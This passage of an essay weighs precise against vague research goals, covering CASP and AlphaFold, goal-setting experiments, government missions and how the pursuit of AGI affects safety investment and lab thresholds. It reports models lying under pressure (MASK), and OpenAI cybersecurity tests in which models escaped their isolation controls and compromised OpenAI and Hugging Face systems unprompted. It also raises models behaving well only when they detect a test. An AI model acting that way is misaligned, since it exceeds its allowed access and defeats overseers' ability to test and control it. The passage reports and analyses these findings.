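In a sidebar to an article by Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Thrun describes how the contests led to Google's self-driving car project. Google's co-founder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and a few years later persuaded Thrun to start the project, now called Waymo. Most of the early team had competed in the contests, including Chris Urmson, who directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. Thrun thinks self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. That is probably too strong, since cheaper sensors and better computers were coming anyway,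 but the contests clearly brought the team together and persuaded Page to fund it.

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the sample is large.

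On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

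The 2007 contest could not have revealed much about the problems that developers faced in the 19 years between it and that suspension. The air base had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the course was far too short to measure safety. A car that injured someone every 10,000 miles on average would be dangerous, but it would still have a 99.4 percent chance of driving 60 miles without hurting anyone. Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles, or 4.5 million times the length of the course, and they still meet situations that their engineers have not prepared them for.

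### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. By the 1970s biologists had good evidence that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the order. Finding a shape by experiment could take months or years.

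In the early 1990s, researchers often announced that they could predict shapes after testing their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew. John Moult and other scientists started a contest in 1994 to find out who was right. It is now called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, and it runs every two years in the same way:

1. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, tell the organizers before they publish it.
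2. The organizers give competitors only the order of the amino acids.
3. Competitors submit predicted shapes by a deadline, usually within days or weeks.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, without knowing who made which.

CASP's organizers don't need to know the answers at the start, so the test is about as safe from leaks as a test can be. The contest also offers no prize money.

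The main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted shape over the real one and checks how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its correct place. It then averages the percentages that fall within four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter):

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Suppose 40 percent of the atoms are within 1 ångström of the right place, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70. Using several distances gives some credit for a roughly correct shape, so teams could see progress long before any prediction was good enough to use.

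Between 2006 and 2016, the best team's typical score on the hardest targets, proteins that don't resemble any known shape, stayed between roughly 30 and 40. Teams improved first at another CASP task, predicting which amino acids end up touching each other. The best team's share of correct predictions rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016. Researchers had learned to look for pairs of positions that change together across related proteins in different species, which suggests that the two are in contact.

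In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered AlphaFold, a system that used deep learning to turn such clues into estimates of the distance between every pair of amino acids. It predicted 24 of the 43 hardest pieces of protein with high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next best team. Its typical score on those 43 was nearly 60. DeepMind then rebuilt the system, and in 2020 its median score was 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all of them. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

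A score of 90 leaves out a lot. The score checks the position of only one atom in each amino acid. If 95 of those atoms in a protein of 100 amino acids are exactly right and the other five are 10 ångströms off, the prediction scores 95, but it may be useless to a chemist if those five form the pocket where a drug would attach. The score also compares the prediction with a single still shape, although many proteins move as they work. Even a perfect prediction doesn't explain how the chain gets from a loose string to its final shape.

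In 2022 the organizers turned to such gaps, adding contests for predicting the shapes of RNA molecules and how small molecules attach to proteins. Older methods did better than deep learning on both. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues that all shared tasks are temporary in this way.

### When a contest is likely to work

CASP works because predictions are checked against a protein's actual structure, which the organizers can't adjust. DARPA's driving contests were nearly as clear-cut, since a car either crossed the line in time or didn't. The speech program had a much weaker test because its organizers left out one number. They fixed the vocabulary, the error rate and the computing power, but set no figure for the complexity of the grammar, which mostly determined how hard the task was.

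Settling the rules is hard even for professionals. Foray and colleagues summarize a study by Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012) of the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline. Murray and colleagues found that the organizers revised the criteria for winning several times, and concluded that a prize is not an easy tool because somebody still has to manage and evaluate the contest. They also found that many modern prizes let the winners patent their results, whereas economists often recommend large prizes because they can reward an invention without giving the inventor exclusive rights to it, as well as attract unusual competitors and spare the funder from supervising anyone's work.

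A contest also needs a goal that is neither trivial nor hopeless with the money on offer, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. The Google Lunar X Prize had a test as clear as Apollo's. A team had to land a privately funded robot on the Moon, move it 500 meters and send back pictures. The organizers extended the deadline several times, then closed the contest in 2018 without a winner. When every team fails, the sponsor keeps the prize money, but the teams lose what they spent.

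CASP's slow years suggest that a contest should also be cheap to repeat. Its organizers could wait 24 years for AlphaFold because laboratories were working out new protein shapes anyway. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known shapes in a public database that scientists had been filling since 1971. The contest measured the progress and made it credible, but the data and the deep learning methods came from researchers working outside it.

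AlphaFold passed a specific test, but a vague goal probably helped to pay for it. DeepMind was founded to build general intelligence. That aim attracted many of its researchers, and Google was willing to fund it years before there was much to sell. Academic groups had worked on the same well-specified problem since the first CASP, with smaller teams and less computing power.

It is hard to judge how much the goal of general intelligence contributed to AlphaFold. In 2021, within months of DeepMind's result, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released a system that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, after hearing DeepMind outline its approach. Academics might have reached that accuracy without DeepMind, perhaps several years later. AlphaFold was also not a general system, since it could only predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's researchers could choose almost any problem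 as part of their work on general intelligence, and for this one they accepted a test designed by other people, whose answers nobody at the company could see.

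## Whether specific goals give better results

Apollo, the genome project and AlphaFold are famous partly because they succeeded, so they probably make specific goals look more useful than they are. Psychologists have better controlled evidence. Since the 1960s they have run hundreds of experiments in which some people get a specific, difficult target and others are told only to do their best.

### Targets against "do your best"

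Edwin Locke began this line of research, and he and Gary Latham later turned it into a general theory of motivation. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task, such as solving arithmetic problems. They give one group a target number that most people would struggle to reach and tell the other group to do its best. Then they compare how many problems each group solved.

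*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) combined 49 studies with 5,844 participants. People with specific, hard goals outperformed people with vague goals or none by 0.44 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with a specific, hard goal does better than about 67 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if goals made no difference. The advantage was 0.57 standard deviations in laboratory studies and 0.35 in field studies.

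That is a respectable effect for something that takes almost no effort. But it doesn't show how much precision alone helps, because the goals were harder as well as more specific. Hard goals beat easy ones by 0.58 standard deviations across 70 studies, so difficulty may account for much of the advantage. Most of the studies were published in journals, which tend to favor positive results.

Feedback seems to matter too. In three studies with 170 people in total, those who had specific, hard goals and got feedback on their performance did better than those who had similar goals without feedback, by 0.87 standard deviations. Three small studies are weak evidence, but they suggest that a precise goal helps less when nobody can recognize partial progress toward it.

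In a second analysis in 1987, Robert Wood, Mento and Locke found that the advantage was smaller for complicated work, such as business simulations and scientific research, than for simple tasks such as brainstorming.

If the task is also unfamiliar, a specific target can do harm. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) cites several experiments in which such targets led to worse performance than telling people to "do your best", and a simulation of air traffic control in which a performance target interfered with learning. Someone learning a task needs to try several methods, and most of them will lower the score at first. A target gives people a reason to stick with the first method that works fairly well. Locke and Latham recommend setting a learning goal instead, such as finding a certain number of ways to do the task. The genome project's planners did something similar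 when they made cheaper sequencing an early objective.

These experiments measure the effect of adding a numerical target to a goal that everyone already understands. A volunteer told to do their best at arithmetic still knows what a right answer is, and so do the judges. Replacing "build AGI" with something testable would be a much bigger change, so none of the experiments quite tests an ill-defined goal.

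### What people neglect when they have a target

Ordóñez and colleagues accept that specific, hard goals improve performance on whatever the goal covers, but they object to the effects on everything else. In one experiment, students proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained grammatical errors and obvious content errors. Students told to fix one kind of error were less likely to correct both kinds than students told simply to do their best. In another, people with difficult targets for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In other experiments, people with hard targets took bigger risks and were more likely to lie about their results, especially when they had narrowly missed the target.

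The article also describes disasters. Ford wanted a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and go on sale in 1970. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Ford met these goals with the Pinto by skipping safety checks, including one on a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision.

CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reported that Locke and Latham replied angrily, in an article whose title asked whether the critics had abandoned good scholarship. They said the case rested largely on anecdotes, and asked about the experiment on lying, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez and colleagues answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that it wasn't typical because few experiments on goals give people an opportunity to cheat, which was their point. They also added another anecdote, about General Motors. In 2002 the company had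 28.2 percent of the American market for cars and light trucks, and its executives wore pins with the number 29. It pursued a 29 percent share with interest-free loans and lost money on its cars.

The critics are right about the experiments, because a researcher who counts only solved problems can't detect harm to anything else. Their anecdotes are much weaker evidence. They picked the Pinto and General Motors because things went badly, just as admirers of moonshots pick Apollo because it went well. They leave out companies that set a sales target and did fine. The proofreading result is harder to dismiss, because it is a controlled version of what happens when AI developers optimize for a benchmark and neglect whatever it leaves out.

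### Searching without a target

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, go further and argue that pursuing a goal can prevent people from reaching it. They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. Their method, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

1. Create a population of simple neural networks, each of which steers one robot.
2. Let each robot drive for a fixed time, and record where it stops.
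3. Score it by how far that point is from the nearest places where other robots have stopped, now or in the past.
4. Copy the highest scorers with small random changes, and save the most unusual stopping points in a permanent archive.
5. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the exit.

The novelty score of a stopping point *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbors, μ₁ to μₖ:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

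The conventional method differs only in the third step, where it scores a robot by how close to the exit it stopped. This score is misleading in the mazes Lehman and Stanley drew, where dead ends lead toward the exit.

Suppose a dead end stops 2 meters short of the exit, behind a wall, while the real route first leads 15 meters away. Under conventional scoring, a robot stuck in the dead end beats one that has started on the real route, so the program keeps copying robots that drive into the wall. Under novelty search, the dead end soon fills up. A robot that stops there, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 meters from its three nearest neighbors, scores only 0.2. One that stops in the empty corridor, 4, 5 and 6 meters from its nearest neighbors, scores 5, so the program copies that one, and some of its descendants get farther along.

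On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in 3 of 40, no better than choosing robots at random (4 of 40). On the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked farther than those rewarded for distance.

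Lehman and Stanley conclude in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." The steps that lead to a distant goal often don't resemble it, so anyone who rewards resemblance to it will discard them.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that rewarding measured progress can mislead a search. The exit was a well-specified milestone, and the program still checked whether each robot had reached it. Straight-line distance failed as a measure of partial progress. Distance along the corridors would have worked well, but only someone who already knew the route could calculate it. The warning applies at least as much to a vague goal that researchers pursue through benchmark scores as to a precise one.

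The maze is a weak guide to science policy for three reasons. Lehman and Stanley designed it to mislead the conventional method. Each attempt took only a fraction of a second of computing, and the successful runs on the harder maze needed about 35,000 attempts on average, but no research agency can fund 35,000 projects to see where they end up. The robots also had no foresight, whereas a scientist who has failed in the same way ten times can usually work out that the approach won't succeed.

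Most importantly, the maze was small and had an exit. Its walls limited the number of new places to go, so a robot that kept looking for new places had to find the exit eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall and let robots wander off indefinitely, novelty search nearly always failed too. Research has no comparable limit, and there are endless new findings that lead nowhere in particular. Lehman and Stanley say that the method is no panacea and works best where the task limits what can happen.

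### Forty-nine government missions

Many governments have taken up missions without much evidence from real programs. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has probably done more than anyone to persuade them to adopt missions. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that public money paid for much of the risky early research behind the internet, satellite navigation and touch screens, which companies later turned into products. She wants governments to go beyond fixing markets and set a direction for innovation, with bold targets and deadlines, while letting firms, universities and agencies find different ways to meet the targets. She thinks the targets should also be inspiring, so that many industries work on them at once.

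This argument for specific goals with open methods has some force. Companies underinvest in research that mostly benefits others, and a shared target can coordinate people who would otherwise wait for each other. But her best-known examples support public funding more than missions. The engineers who built the forerunner of the internet wanted to let researchers share computers, and nobody had given them a target of transforming commerce.

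Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, looked for evidence on how missions turn out. They searched academic databases for papers on missions, followed the citations and added policy reports. They excluded the purely conceptual papers, which were the majority, and kept all 28 that used data of some kind. Those 28 papers describe 49 missions, two-thirds of them in Europe.

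Many of the missions were barely specific. One aimed to "establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape", and another aimed to curb traffic congestion but didn't state by how much. Only 25 of the 49 had a deadline, and managers had extended at least four of those deadlines.

The papers described 29 missions as ongoing, about 16 as successes and 4 as failures. Batbaatar and colleagues rightly distrust the 80 percent success rate this implies for finished missions. Researchers tend to study programs that survived long enough to leave records, and agencies have reason to play down their failures. Very few of the missions had a formal evaluation, and none had a cost-benefit analysis or an estimate of what the same money could have done elsewhere. *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?*, a longer version of the review, covers 51 missions and reaches the same conclusions.

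The paper on their list that comes closest to a counterfactual is one by Mazzucato and Matteo Deleidi from 2021. It used a statistical model of the American economy to compare spending on defense research, as an example of mission-oriented policy, with public spending in general. The research spending did more for growth. This is useful evidence for her side, but it doesn't show whether the missions reached their goals or whether their wording mattered.

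The review appears in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, a book that sets out to criticize missions. In it, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) describe the volume as a "normative critique" and argue that governments should instead create fair conditions for entrepreneurs. Sandström also co-wrote the review, and foundations named after the Wallenberg and Kamprad families, two of Sweden's best-known business dynasties, helped pay for the book. None of this makes the count of missing evaluations wrong, and anyone can check it in the public spreadsheet. But if nobody has measured what missions achieve, critics haven't shown that they waste money either.

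Mazzucato could also reply that most of the 49 weren't really missions. Batbaatar and colleagues agree that few had the measurable, ambitious, time-limited targets that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, requires in its definition. This is a fair defense of her theory, but it is less reassuring for a government that wants to apply it. If officials who set out to run missions usually end up with vague aims, then the policy will often produce vague aims in practice.

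### A million Swedish homes

For its housing program of 1965 to 1974, the Swedish government set a specific goal of building a million homes in ten years, in a country of fewer than 8 million people, and builders completed 1,006,000.

Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023), in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, quote a publication by Sweden's innovation agency in which Dan Hill, Mazzucato and others call the housing program "broadly successful". The publication also says the program's results deserve to be seen in the same light as Apollo's. Henrekson and colleagues call the program overrated. Many people disliked the mass-produced apartment blocks, and about 20,000 apartments stood empty in the early 1970s while the housing shortage continued. Owners later demolished some of the buildings with the help of public money. The economist Assar Lindbeck had argued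 in 1963 that rent control caused the shortage, and if he was right, the program did not address the cause.

The critics overstate parts of their case. The empty apartments were about 2 percent of the program's total, and a million homes must have made a great difference to people who had been waiting for housing. Henrekson and colleagues also link the program's suburbs to later crime and unrest, but it is hard to separate the effects of the buildings from those of lost jobs and changes in who lived there. Hill's publication does acknowledge poor construction and too little attention to building communities.

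Both sides accept that 1,006,000 homes were completed, but they disagree about what the homes were worth, because the target specified only a number, not where the homes should be, how long they should last or whether anyone would want to live in them. The figure also doesn't show how many homes the program added. If builders would have completed 80,000 a year anyway, it added about 200,000, and the government should compare the program's cost with the value of those. Unlike the Human Brain Project's goal, the target was precise enough to show whether the government had kept its promise, but meeting it didn't show that the promise was a good one.

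### Clear goals where the science is ready

Batbaatar and colleagues did find that missions built around technology or agriculture seemed to succeed more often than those aimed at social or ecological problems. The result is tentative because only about 20 missions had finished, and there are exceptions. The Metroliner, an American attempt at high-speed rail during the Apollo years, had a well-defined technical aim but failed.

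The economist Richard Nelson's work suggests that the pattern may come from how well people understand a problem, rather than from clearer goals. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon couldn't teach poor children in its cities to read. Looking back in 2011, he wrote that the main obstacle was less a matter of politics than of knowledge, since nobody could see a clear path to a solution. People can usually write a precise goal for a problem they already half understand, and they are also more likely to solve that problem, however they word the goal.

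Comparing the success rates of clear and vague goals can mislead. Suppose there are 100 problems that science is ready to solve and 100 that it isn't. A large program will solve 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, however its goal is worded. If program managers set clear goals for 80 of the ready problems and only 20 of the others, the programs with clear goals will succeed 50 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, even though the wording has no effect.

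| Goal | Ready problems solved | Other problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50% |
| Vague | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20% |

Managers would gain nothing by switching to clear goals, even though programs with clear goals succeed two and a half times as often. An evaluator who compared the two rows would still recommend clear goals to everyone. Managers who took that advice might even do worse if the only precise targets they could write for the less understood problems were bad proxies.

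The protein contest avoids this difficulty because its goal stayed nearly the same while the science changed. The goal was just as clear during the slow decade before 2016 as when AlphaFold arrived, so clarity can't explain the sudden progress. The clear goal did help people notice the progress quickly and believe it.

A funder could test the effect of wording more directly, at least for small grants. It could take proposals on problems that experts judge to be about equally ready, then randomly choose which teams must commit to written milestones and which get only a broad aim. Ten years later, it could ask outside scientists to rate the results without telling them which teams had milestones. Batbaatar and colleagues describe no such test among their 49 missions.

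## How the goal of general intelligence affects investment in safety

In the proofreading experiment, students given a target for one kind of error were less likely to correct both kinds. Critics of the pursuit of AGI worry that developers who chase higher scores neglect safety in the same way. Safety here means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions.

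The goal of general intelligence could affect safety work in three ways. First, if investors and customers reward measurable progress, developers may neglect safety work, which is harder to measure. Second, a system meant to do almost anything is hard to test, so developers learn less from each test. Only the third effect comes directly from the goal's vagueness. Because nobody agrees when AGI begins, a promise to take more care near AGI has no clear starting point.

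### Why measurable work crowds out other work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when one person has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them well. Its example is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

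In the model, an employee divides attention among tasks, and the employer sees only measures that mix effort with chance. The employer can pay a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If the measure is noisy, the bonus makes the employee's pay a gamble, and the employer has to compensate an employee who dislikes risk. For one measure, the cost of that risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

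where r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the typical error doubles, the same bonus costs four times as much. So employers pay smaller bonuses for work that is hard to measure, and employees neglect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best response can be to cut the bonus for the easily measured work too, sometimes all the way to a fixed wage.

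An AI lab faces a similar choice. Suppose it has 100 units of money and computing power, puts x into capability and y into safety, and tries to maximize

$$a\sqrt{x} + b\sqrt{y}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The lab's reward per unit of result is a for capability and b for safety, so it does best by giving safety 100b²/(a² + b²) units.

| Reward for safety, relative to capability | Units for capability | Units for safety | Safety results |
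|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 94 | 6 | 2.4 |
| A fifth | 96 | 4 | 2.0 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any lab's actual spending. The share falls quickly because it depends on the square of the ratio. The reward for safety could be low because nobody can measure the results or because no customer pays for them, and the lab's budget would look the same either way.

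A precise definition of AGI wouldn't solve this problem, and could make it worse by making capability easier to reward. Better measures of safety would help more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict the work that competes for attention. For a lab, that could mean funding a separate safety team, or refusing to train a stronger model until the lab has met some condition.

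### What developers spend on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a separate team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20 percent. OpenAI published no accounting of the team's computing power at the time.

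The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and that amount would become a smaller share as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall to 10 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after four. The wording didn't specify whether the group would get this amount every year or only once over the whole period. Although the group had its own job, it drew on the same chips as colleagues whose results were much easier to show to customers.

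In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported a computing overhead of about 20 percent for OpenAI's new monitoring. If that means monitoring adds a fifth to the computing used by the monitored models, it takes about a sixth of the combined total. That would be a substantial share, but it is used to watch existing models, so it doesn't belatedly fulfill the 2023 pledge, which was for research.

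Figures for the whole field are older and rougher. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. It defined safety broadly, including topics such as fairness and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), but it could count only published work. In a 2025 forum post, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other work. That estimate is partly based on guesses about company teams, and there is no matching total for AI as a whole.

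None of these figures shows whether developers spend too little on safety, because that depends on how much the research costs and how hard the problem is. The figures also depend on what counts as safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a way to train a system from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. Developers later used the same idea to turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Counting all such training as safety gives a much larger safety budget than counting none of it.

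### Safety tests that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a way to check some of these labels. They use "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading.
2. Combine the scores into one capability score, using the weighted average on which the models differ most. For chat models this accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
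3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and measure how closely the two rankings agree.

A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

| Safety test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
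|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise AI on difficult questions | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

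A developer could raise the first four scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The negative results are more worrying because they suggest that capability gains were making some behavior worse.

How strongly a safety measure correlates with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One measure of calibration error had only a 20 percent correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, had a 95.5 percent correlation. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. An overconfident model that is 99 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time gets about 0.05. Ren and colleagues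 consider the Brier score useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but misleading for comparing models.

Developers can also use a test for a purpose its designers didn't intend. One test of social bias includes, for comparison, a set of questions whose answers are clear from the text. Google DeepMind reported scores on that set as a safety measure, even though they had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

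A high correlation doesn't prove that safety work was useless. Companies that could afford the largest models could probably also afford the most safety training, which would make the two rankings agree even if that training produced all the improvement in safety. Twenty-six models from 2024 are also a small and dated sample. And some capability gains make systems safer. For example, a model that knows more medicine is less likely to give dangerous advice. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on what won't improve simply because models become more capable. That is a good rule for dividing a research budget, but a regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe should still count improvements that came from capability.

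Ren and others followed their own advice in 2025 with a test of honesty called MASK. They ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then put it under pressure to say something else. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so honest mistakes don't lose points. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. So researchers can measure at least one part of safety separately from general ability.

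### Testing a system with no stated job

Even with better tests, developers need a list of situations to test. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety, whereas standard engineering principles work for systems with specific uses (abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society). According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they want developers to build well-defined, well-scoped systems.

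Sampling is part of the difficulty. If a model completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 tasks of that kind. That could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even this estimate holds only if the million uses resemble the thousand tests, and a general system is appealing because people will use it for things nobody has tried.

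OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio urged governments to prepare for AI systems that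 nobody can test safely. Giving a very capable system a real opportunity to do damage is dangerous, but if the opportunity is fake, the system may notice and behave well only for the test.

Gebru and Torres are right that a tester needs a defined job to test against, but the job can be defined for each deployment instead of for the whole system. A hospital can test a general model as a writer of medical notes and forbid other uses. Regulators similarly approve a drug for certain illnesses, although it could affect the body in many other ways. This works less well for a chatbot open to everyone or an agent with access to a company's computers, because the customer decides what the job is.

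The testing problem also comes from the system's breadth, not from the vagueness of the word AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula defines general intelligence exactly, and a machine that scored well on it would be even harder to test than today's models. If developers stopped talking about AGI but kept selling systems that do almost anything, those systems would be just as hard to test.

### When safety duties begin

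Vagueness matters when someone ties a promise to AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this test means forecasting the date of an event with no agreed definition. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic and Google, and no independent judge could rule that it has broken its promise.

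Developers and lawmakers have tried to write triggers for safety rules that don't mention AGI. The simplest is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which anyone with the records can check. But a more efficient developer can train a more capable model with fewer calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one set of rules tied to legal compute thresholds and another, the company's Preparedness Framework, that doesn't depend on them.

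OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safety measures apply. The "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity has a fairly concrete test, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had met it. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. Disagreement about the timing of AGI made no difference to this decision.

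Even so, by August 2026 OpenAI considered the framework, most of which it had written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Rewriting the rules was sensible if they no longer fitted the danger. But a company that can rewrite its thresholds as it approaches them has some of the freedom that an ill-defined goal gives managers.

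### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

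To apply this seemingly exact number, someone has to decide how to measure overall progress, which years to compare and how much of the change to credit to AI. The company's evidence for an earlier judgment was thin. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, most of the tests were saturated by February 2026, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide that it hadn't reached its threshold at the time. METR found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's size and framing, among other things, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it (METR (2026)).

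In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

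METR published its own assessment on November 5, after 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

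Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had already concluded from the published figures that Anthropic had met the threshold.

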